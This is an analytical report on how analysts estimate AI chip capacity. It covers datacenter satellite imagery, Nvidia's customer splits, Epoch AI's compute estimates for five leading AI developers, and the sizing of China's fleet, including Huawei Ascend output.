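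Projects also miss deadlines, and images can show how far behind they are. The neocloud Nebius expected 100 megawatts at its New Jersey campus by the end of 2025. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, used a satellite image from mid-December to show workers still installing the second batch of cooling units, and estimated that about 25 megawatts were running. In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structure of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman was complete. An image from that month, in the study by the Federation of American Scientists, shows unfinished foundations.

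A dispute in spring 2026 shows how much a total depends on the definition of capacity. News reports said that half of the US capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which counted about 12 gigawatts due in 2026 and only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, and that the projects in trouble were mostly early announcements that no careful forecaster would have expected in 2026. They are probably right about the announcements, since companies in Texas have asked the grid operator to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new demand, nearly five times the state's record peak. But SemiAnalysis, which published the reply, sells a competing dataset, and its main evidence is that its own forecast for hyperscalers' sites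 moved by only about 1% in six months, which doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

Even a finished building may be idle. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) described Amazon sites that looked complete from above but were not yet earning meaningful revenue, after problems assembling the Trainium systems.

The chip model matters most when an analyst converts power into H100e. The same 100 megawatts of IT power could supply:

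- 68,000 H100s, or 68,000 H100e
- 48,000 B200s, or about 122,000 H100e
- 59,000 TPU v7s, or about 137,000 H100e

Satellite images can't show which chip model a building holds. Epoch usually infers the model from its database of chip owners, with a lag of one quarter. For example, it assumes B200s for a Microsoft building that opened in spring 2025, and a mix of TPU v6e and v7 for a Google building that opened in early 2026. A site's H100e estimate therefore depends partly on chipmakers' revenue, although its power estimate does not.

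Projections depend even more on assumptions about chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100e, and expects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028. Power rises by two-thirds and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5, so most of the projected growth in capacity comes from the type of chips that Epoch expects Google to install.

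### How much of the world's capacity the site lists cover

Adding up known sites gives a world total only if the list is nearly complete, and the early lists were far from complete. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected about 500 systems from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. They compared their total with estimates of chip production and concluded that they had captured 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. Coverage was better where companies publicised their systems. The list included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, but few of Google's TPUs, because Google rarely discloses where it installs them.

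Satellite images and permits have improved coverage because they can reveal sites that no company has announced. Epoch AI's data centre database launched in November 2025 with 13 large US sites, which held about 2.5 million H100e, or about 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December the estimate had risen to 46%.

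The 90% interval around that 46% runs from 30% to 79%. Small sites make up much of what is missing, because Epoch gives priority to large campuses and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave, the biggest neocloud, has 850 megawatts spread over 43 data centres, an average of 20 megawatts each. The 99 sites in Epoch's database average about 200 megawatts of total power, so a list of the largest campuses could miss most of CoreWeave's capacity.

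The trackers sometimes disagree about the large sites too. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

We can't yet use site lists to check the world total estimated from chip sales, because Epoch uses that total to calculate the share of the world's chips at the listed sites. If Epoch had overestimated the world's deployed chips by 20%, those sites would hold about 55% of the true total instead of 46%, and the satellite images would not reveal the mistake.

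## Dividing the chips among owners and users

Even if analysts knew exactly how many chips Nvidia had sold, they would not know how many Microsoft owns. To estimate each company's share, they divide the world's chips among the buyers, then divide some buyers' chips among the AI developers that rent or share them. The first step was simple for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium until 2026, because each company kept its own chips. Nvidia's chips go to many buyers, and Nvidia discloses little about how many each one gets.

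### What Nvidia discloses about its customers

Nvidia's accounts give the shares of its largest direct customers without naming them. One made up 22% of revenue in the year to January 2026 and another 14%, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. These figures don't show who owns the chips, because many direct customers are firms such as Foxconn and Dell that build servers and sell them on. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia itself doesn't know exactly who ends up with its chips. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, it calls its revenue by indirect customer "an estimation", based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

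Analysts rely instead on Nvidia's remarks about its biggest customers as a group, who make up about half of data centre revenue, but the group keeps changing. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. On that reading, if the cloud providers account for 50% of data centre revenue, the hyperscalers account for about 60%.

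When Nvidia switched to reporting data centre revenue by type of customer in May 2026, it recalculated the split for quarters back to early 2024. The "Hyperscale" group covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, but Nvidia doesn't list them. In August Nvidia moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and it revised all the earlier quarters. The table compares the three versions.

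| Quarter ending | Nvidia's remark at the time | Hyperscale share, May 2026 version | Hyperscale share, August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers, roughly 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |

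The reported share for the quarter to January 2026 rose from "slightly over 50%" to 68%, though the underlying sales were the same. The April 2025 row is a problem for Epoch's reading. Hyperscale should include Meta, yet the hyperscale share in the May version is 45%, lower than the share Nvidia had given for the cloud providers alone. Either the older phrase covered more companies than Epoch assumes, or Nvidia changed how it traces indirect buyers.

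Subtracting the May version from the August one gives the purchases of the company that moved, which were $6.1 billion in fiscal 2025, $18.1 billion in fiscal 2026 and $5.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026. According to Benzinga (2026), Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thinks the company is SpaceX, which began renting out its data centres in 2026. The fiscal 2025 figure fits SpaceX well, since the 200,000 Hopper GPUs at xAI's Colossus 1 would cost $6 billion at $30,000 each. But Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April, which would be $2.4 billion, less than half the $5.2 billion.

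If Munster named the right company, xAI owned far more at the end of 2025 than the 550,000 H100e Epoch estimates. At $45,000 per Blackwell GPU including networking, $18.1 billion buys about 400,000 GPUs, or 1 million H100e, in addition to its Hopper GPUs. Epoch counted mostly what was running in xAI's data centres and acknowledges that this lags behind purchases. The $18.1 billion also exceeds SpaceX's entire 2025 AI capex of $12.7 billion, though outside investors own part of Colossus 2 and may have paid for some of the chips.

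Nvidia very occasionally gives a number for one customer. It said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business would deploy 2 million more GPUs by about July 2028. That is around a million a year, but it is a plan for future quarters, which estimators cannot yet check.

### Splitting the total among five companies

To estimate individual companies' shares, Epoch starts from two sets of analysts' estimates for 2024. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and Omdia estimated chip counts. Epoch rescales Omdia's counts so that the five companies add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, which keeps the ratios between the companies but discards the absolute numbers. It then averages the two sources and divides by 0.88 to get shares of data centre revenue, because data centre products made up 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and hyperscalers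 presumably don't buy gaming cards.

| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, rescaled | Epoch's share of data centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | about 9% |
| Alphabet | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | about 9% |
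| Oracle | none | 125,000 | 4.7% | about 5% | 7–8% |

Both sources put Microsoft's share at about twice Meta's, and The Information also reported that Microsoft was Nvidia's biggest customer in 2024. The smaller shares are less certain. In August 2024 Bloomberg's analysts estimated Alphabet's share at 7% and Amazon's at 6%, but by January 2025 they ranked Amazon above Alphabet. Epoch uses 7% for Alphabet before the conversion, although the average of the three estimates is 6.3%.

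In January 2024 Meta said it would buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than the 224,000 in Omdia's estimate. The planned purchase would be 12.5% of Epoch's total of about 2.7 million Hoppers. Meta never confirmed whether it met the plan, and Omdia's figures may cover only part of the year.

Neither firm's split covers 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100e as in 2024. For that year, Epoch looked for shares that fit both Nvidia's remarks and the companies' capex. The 2024 shares give Microsoft, Amazon and Google a combined 37% and Oracle less than 8%, so the large cloud providers total less than 45%, compared with the roughly 50% Nvidia was reporting. Epoch therefore raised Amazon's and Google's shares by about two points each and increased Oracle's too.

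This step assumes that Meta isn't one of Nvidia's "large cloud providers", which the April 2025 row gives reason to doubt. If Meta was included in the 50%, Amazon's and Google's shares didn't need to be raised. Epoch's account of the changes also isn't fully consistent, because it also moves one percentage point from Google to Amazon, which should leave Amazon at 11% and Google at 9%, but its final figures are about 9% for both.

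Some direct evidence suggests that neither company cut back sharply. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. An order of $10 billion is about 5% of Nvidia's data centre revenue for the year, and Epoch mostly rules out a share of 5% or less. But customers cancelled or delayed some of these orders after the racks overheated.

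Epoch's total for the five companies looks more reliable than its estimates of their individual shares. Weighted by revenue, those shares come to about 57% for fiscal 2026. Nvidia's May split, published a month after Epoch wrote up its method, gives 55%. Nvidia's August figure of 64% is less comparable because it includes a sixth company.

### Why Epoch raised Meta's share

Meta's increase came from its capex. Epoch multiplied Nvidia's data centre revenue by Meta's assumed share and compared the result with what Meta spent in total. With fiscal 2026 standing in for calendar 2025, the calculation is:

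$193.7 billion × 11% ÷ $72 billion ≈ 30%

$193.7 billion × 13% ÷ $72 billion ≈ 35%

By the same method, Nvidia already accounted for about 30% of Meta's capex in 2024. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's part of that capex would have fallen slightly in 2025, even though AI was driving most of the capex growth. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%. The two added points account for roughly 190,000 of the approximately 1.24 million H100e by which Epoch estimates Meta's Nvidia fleet grew that year.

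The reasoning is plausible, but other explanations also fit. Epoch estimates that AMD chips made up about a fifth of Meta's computing power, and Meta was also paying for buildings that would hold later chips, so Nvidia's share of the budget could have shrunk while AI's share grew. Epoch also sketched a second model that estimates each company's Nvidia spending directly from its capex. That model gives about 11% for Meta, the figure Epoch had just revised, and 18% for Microsoft. Using 18% instead of 21% would cut Microsoft's estimated Nvidia purchases for 2025 by a seventh.

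The estimate of Oracle's share rests on even less evidence. Based on capex alone, Oracle would account for around 6% of Nvidia's sales, and Epoch raised this to 7–8% because so much of Oracle's capex goes on equipment. As a check, Epoch calculates that this share would have given Oracle just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of 2025, with about half going to the Abilene campus. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene. That is $100,000 per GPU, more than twice the per-GPU cost of such racks, so the $40 billion probably covered other things or more chips.

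### The discount for large buyers

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because large buyers pay less per chip. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for the same servers. Suppose hyperscalers buy a fraction h of all chips at a discount d, and everyone else pays the full price P. The average price is then P × (1 − hd), and the hyperscalers' price is P × (1 − d). Dividing revenue by the average price undercounts the hyperscalers' chips, and the correction is the ratio of the two prices:

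(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 0.5, this is 0.975 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.03 for a 5% discount and 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06 for a 10% discount. Microsoft's 21% share of revenue becomes about 22% of the chips. The correction is right in principle, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in the shares themselves.

Epoch also assumes that hyperscalers buy the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. A company that received its Blackwells early would have more computing power per dollar than this assumption implies, and the discount formula does not correct for this.

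### AMD, the remainder and the TPUs that leave Google

AMD's chips are harder to divide among customers than Nvidia's. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 50% of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch extends these shares to 2025, with a range of 30% to 60% for Meta. A fifth of Meta's estimated fleet therefore depends largely on Omdia's 2024 estimate for a single chip.

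Epoch puts the chips it can't assign to a named company into "Other", which is about a quarter of Nvidia's total. Neoclouds probably own most of these chips. Tesla is one of the few other owners with a published number, 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Because this category is a remainder, any overestimate of the hyperscalers' holdings leads to an underestimate of the neoclouds'.

TPUs became harder to assign to owners in 2026. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPU v7s from Broadcom, and Epoch expected Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. But a financing vehicle, AI XPV Platform, owns the racks for the first gigawatt, so a strict count by owner would assign those racks to AI XPV Platform instead of Anthropic.

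### From owners to users: OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the compute available to five developers rather than the compute they own. Idle chips count if the developer could use them.

OpenAI is the easiest case to follow. It gave its capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converts this to H100e in four steps:

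1. Because OpenAI rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt, the starting figure is 1,900 megawatts, give or take 50.
2. Epoch gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power. In the other 10% of cases it treats the figure as facility power and divides by 1.1 to 1.7. It also lets the true capacity be 0.9 to 1.2 times what OpenAI stated. The middle result is 1,950 megawatts.
3. As for CoreWeave, it assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales outside China, here after a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so older chips stay in its fleet.
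4. It divides the power among the chip models and adds up their ratings.

A simplified version is possible by hand. Epoch's mix for the end of 2025 is about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells, at 1,453 and 2,090 watts each:

148 × 1,453 + 100 × 2,090 ≈ 424,000 watts

148 × 1.00 + 100 × 2.53 = 401 H100e

That is about 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,950 megawatts would power 1.84 million H100e, in about 1.14 million physical chips. Epoch's full simulation gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimate is lower at least partly because it includes A100s, an older chip that does much less computing per watt.

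Step 2 is the most doubtful. If OpenAI meant the power of whole sites, Epoch says the answer would be just over 1 million H100e, which is below the bottom of the interval. Epoch prefers to read the figure as IT power because technology companies usually quote that and because the alternative gives a surprisingly low number. The second reason depends on a prior idea of how much compute OpenAI has.

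Spending provides a separate check. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly at that pace, it was running at about $24.5 billion a year by the end of December. Epoch's version of this calculation gives 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e for each hour:

$24.5 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 1.64 million ≈ $1.70

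A price of $1.30 per H100e-hour would give 2.15 million H100e, and $2.00 would give 1.4 million. SemiAnalysis surveys from August 2025 put three-year rentals between $1.30 and $1.60, so the check would also support a somewhat higher figure. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000. Epoch prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for that date, while spending totals cover a whole year.

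### DeepMind and Meta's lab

DeepMind's figure starts from Google's fleet, which is among the better-known ones, and then depends on how Google shares it out. Epoch begins with 4.98 million H100e owned and takes 69% as running, or 3.42 million. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the half that Google says its cloud business gets, mainly to serve businesses that pay for Gemini, and that DeepMind uses 57% of the internal half:

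3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Almost all of that width comes from the two guesses, which Epoch puts at 20% to 60% for the cloud half and 40% to 80% for the internal half. With Google's fleet held fixed, the low ends of both ranges give 1.03 million and the high ends give 2.39 million.

The outside evidence narrows this very little. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch points out that, if so, adding the compute that serves Gemini to consumers could use up the whole internal half, leaving nothing for search, advertising or maps. Alphabet also reported $16.8 billion in 2025 under a cost line that is mostly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, so DeepMind's research budget was probably similar, but Alphabet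 doesn't say how much of its line went on chips. Google also hasn't said whether its "half" is a share of power, money or computing speed.

The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI lab, has the same problem. Epoch counts 74% of Meta's 2.31 million H100e as running and assigns 52% of those to the lab, with a range of 33% to 80%. Adding about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity gives a total of about 1 million. Epoch calls the 52% "vibe-sy". It is based partly on off-hand podcast remarks by analysts who thought 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommendation systems.

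Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, but the lab could still have received most of the AI spending. Suppose 70% of capex went to AI and 51% to the core business. The 30% not spent on AI all belongs to the core business, which leaves 21% of capex for recommendation systems, or 30% of the AI spending.

### Anthropic and its rival's memo

Anthropic had not published a total for its capacity in 2025, so Epoch uses a figure from OpenAI. In a memo to investors in April 2026, OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and itself at 1.9. OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number for Anthropic because, as Quartz reported, it was using the figures to argue that its rival was short of compute while both companies were preparing to sell shares.

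Epoch widens the range to 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts and assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips draw about half of the power. Trainium2 provides 754 H100e per megawatt and the rest of the fleet about 977, so the central estimate is 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising the assumed Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Anthropic's reported spending suggests a lower total. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, although the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. If its spending grew smoothly from $2.5 billion in 2024, it would have reached about $10.8 billion a year by December 2025. At the $1.70 an hour per H100e implied for OpenAI, that would rent about 720,000 H100e, below Epoch's interval. To reach 1.19 million, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.03 an hour or increase its spending more sharply late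 in the year. Both are possible, and the lower price could be explained by its use of Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips.

The physical evidence favours the higher figure. Epoch estimates that two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, not counting Nvidia chips or TPUs. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips, which is at least 656,000 H100e and about 870 megawatts. Epoch's model implies that Anthropic had about 820,000 of these chips at the end of December, so the two figures are consistent if it added roughly 180,000 in under four months. Anthropic's statement is good evidence for only the Trainium part of the estimate.

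### Who counts the compute that clouds use to serve a model

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which run the models on chips in their own data centres. Epoch assigns this compute according to each developer's accounts. Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue, so Epoch counts the compute as Anthropic's. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models and recorded only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total.

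Epoch AI's compute totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models and OpenAI's does not. The chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models might increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, down from Epoch's earlier upper bound of 50%. Epoch estimates that cloud serving accounts for about 10% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI has about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute in the published totals, about 1.6 times if cloud serving is excluded for both, and up to 1.8 times if it is included for both.

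It is better to include chips that another company uses to run a developer's models when measuring how much hardware runs those models, but to leave them out when judging what the developer could train next. OpenAI, for example, couldn't have moved Microsoft's chips to research.

### Which rankings hold up

Epoch AI published these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval | Main source of the width |
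|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Meaning of the power figure, mix of chips |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's power estimate |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Share of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | How much of Colossus 2 was running |

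Two intervals can overlap even when one developer is very likely ahead of the other. A rough way to see how likely is to assume that each interval is a bell curve in ratios and that the errors are independent. The chances then come out as follows:

| Claim | Approximate chance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had more than DeepMind | 60% |
| OpenAI had more than Anthropic | 90% |
| OpenAI had more than Meta's lab | 95% |
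| DeepMind had more than Anthropic | 80% |
| Anthropic had more than Meta's lab | 70% |
| Meta's lab had more than SpaceXAI | 95% |

A list that places OpenAI first and DeepMind second is therefore little better than a guess about their order, and the order of Anthropic and Meta's lab is also uncertain. Epoch calls OpenAI's lead over Anthropic almost certain, because OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money by then. SpaceXAI was very probably fifth, and its interval is narrow because SpaceX's prospectus gives GPU counts for its data centres. Epoch has since raised its median slightly, to 635,000 H100e.

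The choice of which chips to count can matter as much as the evidence. If counting the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models added the full 25% to OpenAI's total, the chance that OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind would rise from about 60% to over 80%. Including them is arguably fairer, since DeepMind's total already includes the chips that Google's cloud uses to serve Gemini.

Epoch's broader claim, that these five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute, depends on the deployment lag. The median estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the chips running worldwide if the lag was one quarter and 51% if it was two. But a longer lag also lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab, because they are calculated from chips owned, and this reduces the two-quarter share to about 47%.

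## Estimating China's fleet

Estimates for American developers usually start from figures the company has published, such as OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts or Meta's capex. Analysts of China seldom have such figures. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, keeps its output secret. Buyers who violate US export rules hide their purchases, and American cloud companies don't say how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers.

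The fullest public total comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria wrote for the ChinaTalk newsletter in spring 2026. He estimated four parts of the total separately.

| Part of the fleet | Median H100e | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Analysts' counts, company reports |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' revenue |
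| Chips that entered against US rules | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Court cases, press investigations |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Tenders, reports on data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

About 1.8 million of these H100e are in China itself. Epoch AI's figure of about 1 million for Chinese owners is lower mainly because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips from several smaller Chinese designers.

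The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. It would be right only if Zakaria had erred in the same direction on every part. If the errors are independent, the same inputs give roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the ranges for smuggled and rented chips are partly guesses, and Zakaria claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

A companion article by Nick Corvino worked from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both writers described large uncertainties. A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) The comment doesn't give the number format. If the figure is for 16-bit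 operations, at which an H100 does about 0.99 petaflops, the total is 1.6 million H100e, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, the total is only 0.8 million.

### Foreign chips bought legally

Legal purchases are the best-known part because Nvidia reports its revenue and designed separate models for China. The A800 and H800, on sale there until October 2023, had slower links between chips than the A100 and H100 but about the same arithmetic speed. The much slower H20 replaced them until the United States restricted it in April 2025. ChinaTalk's count, which relies mostly on Epoch's data, comes to nearly 2 million chips:

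- 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100e
- 116,000 H800s, or 116,000 H100e
- 198,000 A100s, or 62,000 H100e
- 121,000 A800s, or 38,000 H100e
- about 35,000 AMD chips, or 22,000 H100e

H20s make up three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the H100e total. Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving models because of its high memory bandwidth. If so, the H100e total understates how many users these chips can serve.

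The A100 estimate is the least certain. Nvidia sold the chip worldwide, and Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of the units. Nvidia did not publish revenue for the A800 or H800, so Epoch infers their volumes from China's share of sales at the time. These totals exclude the H200. Nvidia had US licences to sell it in China but had not shipped any there by the end of January 2026.

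### Huawei in 2025

Huawei's main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the 910C, which puts two 910B-class dies in one package. Epoch AI rates the 910B at 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second and doubles that for the 8-bit format, which gives 0.28 to 0.40 H100e per chip. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch also doubles that chip's 16-bit speed and gets 0.76 to 0.81 H100e. The table uses 0.34 for the 910B and 0.78 for the 910C.

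The highest estimate comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report. Bernstein is an investment research firm. The Bloomberg row is based on its September 2025 article, which Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The Financial Times row is a production plan that TrendForce (2025) relayed in February.

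| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All chips | Dies | H100e | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million | 560,000 | Chips shipped, with dies from any source |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million | 390,000 | Production |
| Bloomberg | up to 400,000, by subtraction | 300,000 | up to 700,000 | up to 1 million | up to 370,000 | Expected output, including dies in stock |
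| Financial Times | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 180,000 | Huawei's plan early in the year |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | at most 200,000 | 200,000–400,000 | 70,000–160,000 | Production capacity |

Bloomberg's figure looks like less than half of Bernstein's because it counts only 910Cs, of which it reported 300,000, while Bernstein's 700,000 includes both 910Bs and 910Cs. Bloomberg also reported up to 1 million dies. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 600,000 and leave up to 400,000 for 910Bs. That would bring the total to as many as 700,000 chips, almost exactly Bernstein's figure.

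SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei turned about 40% more dies into chips than Bernstein does. This is a real disagreement, since SemiAnalysis distinguishes dies from packages, even though its estimate of 653,000 910Cs is close to the 600,000 dies in Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and about 1.05 million 910Cs, which works only at two dies per 910C.

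### Why the Commerce Department's number was so low

Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary of commerce, gave the 200,000 figure at a congressional hearing in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported it as the number of chips Huawei would be able to make. Anabelle Colaco quoted Kessler as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". A company with a stockpile can sell far more chips than it has the capacity to make.

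According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. The chips that SemiAnalysis counts as shipped in 2024 and 2025 would have required about 2.0 million dies, so the stockpile could have supplied both years without any dies from SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap also cites a teardown of a 910C that revealed TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

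Epoch suggests that the 200,000 may include only chips made entirely in China. That can't be strictly right either, because Chinese firms had shipped hardly any high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by then, so the total would have been close to zero. Kessler more likely meant chips with Chinese-made dies, regardless of where their memory was made. In that case, his figure and shipments of 800,000 could both be correct.

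SemiAnalysis disputes even the narrower claim. Patel and colleagues there called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" and expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had the memory to finish. Outsiders can't settle this, partly because they don't know SMIC's yield. In February 2025, the Financial Times put it at nearly 40% for Huawei's latest chips. In May, an analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated about 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The higher yield would give about a third more chips from the same wafers.

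The difference between the number of chips made and the number sold explains less. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would sell 200,000 910Cs to customers and keep about 100,000 for its own cloud unit and possibly state projects. That accounts for a gap of about 100,000 chips, but not one of 600,000.

### What later counts confirmed

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to a count by the research firm IDC that Reuters saw in April 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, 2026). IDC's count is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's total and four times the Commerce Department's. It also agrees with a spring 2025 Wall Street Journal report, relayed by TrendForce, that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000.

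However, IDC's categories may be broader than the other estimators'. It counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China that year. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s from February 2025 until the restrictions stopped sales in April, or roughly 400,000 chips at Epoch's price, so IDC must be including cheaper cards, older stock, smuggled chips or some mixture of these. If it also includes Huawei's cheaper cards, its match with SemiAnalysis is partly coincidence.

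IDC's reported total doesn't give the split between models, which matters more than the total for computing power. With SemiAnalysis's mix, 812,000 chips equal about 570,000 H100e, and with Bernstein's even split they equal about 455,000. Epoch uses 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, mainly because SemiAnalysis's estimate is more detailed. This gives 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's 390,000 and Bloomberg's 370,000 both fall below that interval, which seems too narrow given that nobody outside Huawei has a count of 910Cs.

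Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gave Huawei's 2024 output as 200,000 910Bs, a figure the Financial Times also used. Epoch has since raised its estimate for that year to 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs, after finding that the Chinese news site 36kr, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein all put the 910B at 400,000 to 450,000.

### Huawei in 2026

Forecasts for 2026 disagreed even about the direction. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall unless it could smuggle in memory. They thought foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could supply only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The same month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip:

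600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies

Epoch's 2026 study now estimates 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100e. The estimate adds up the chips that each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
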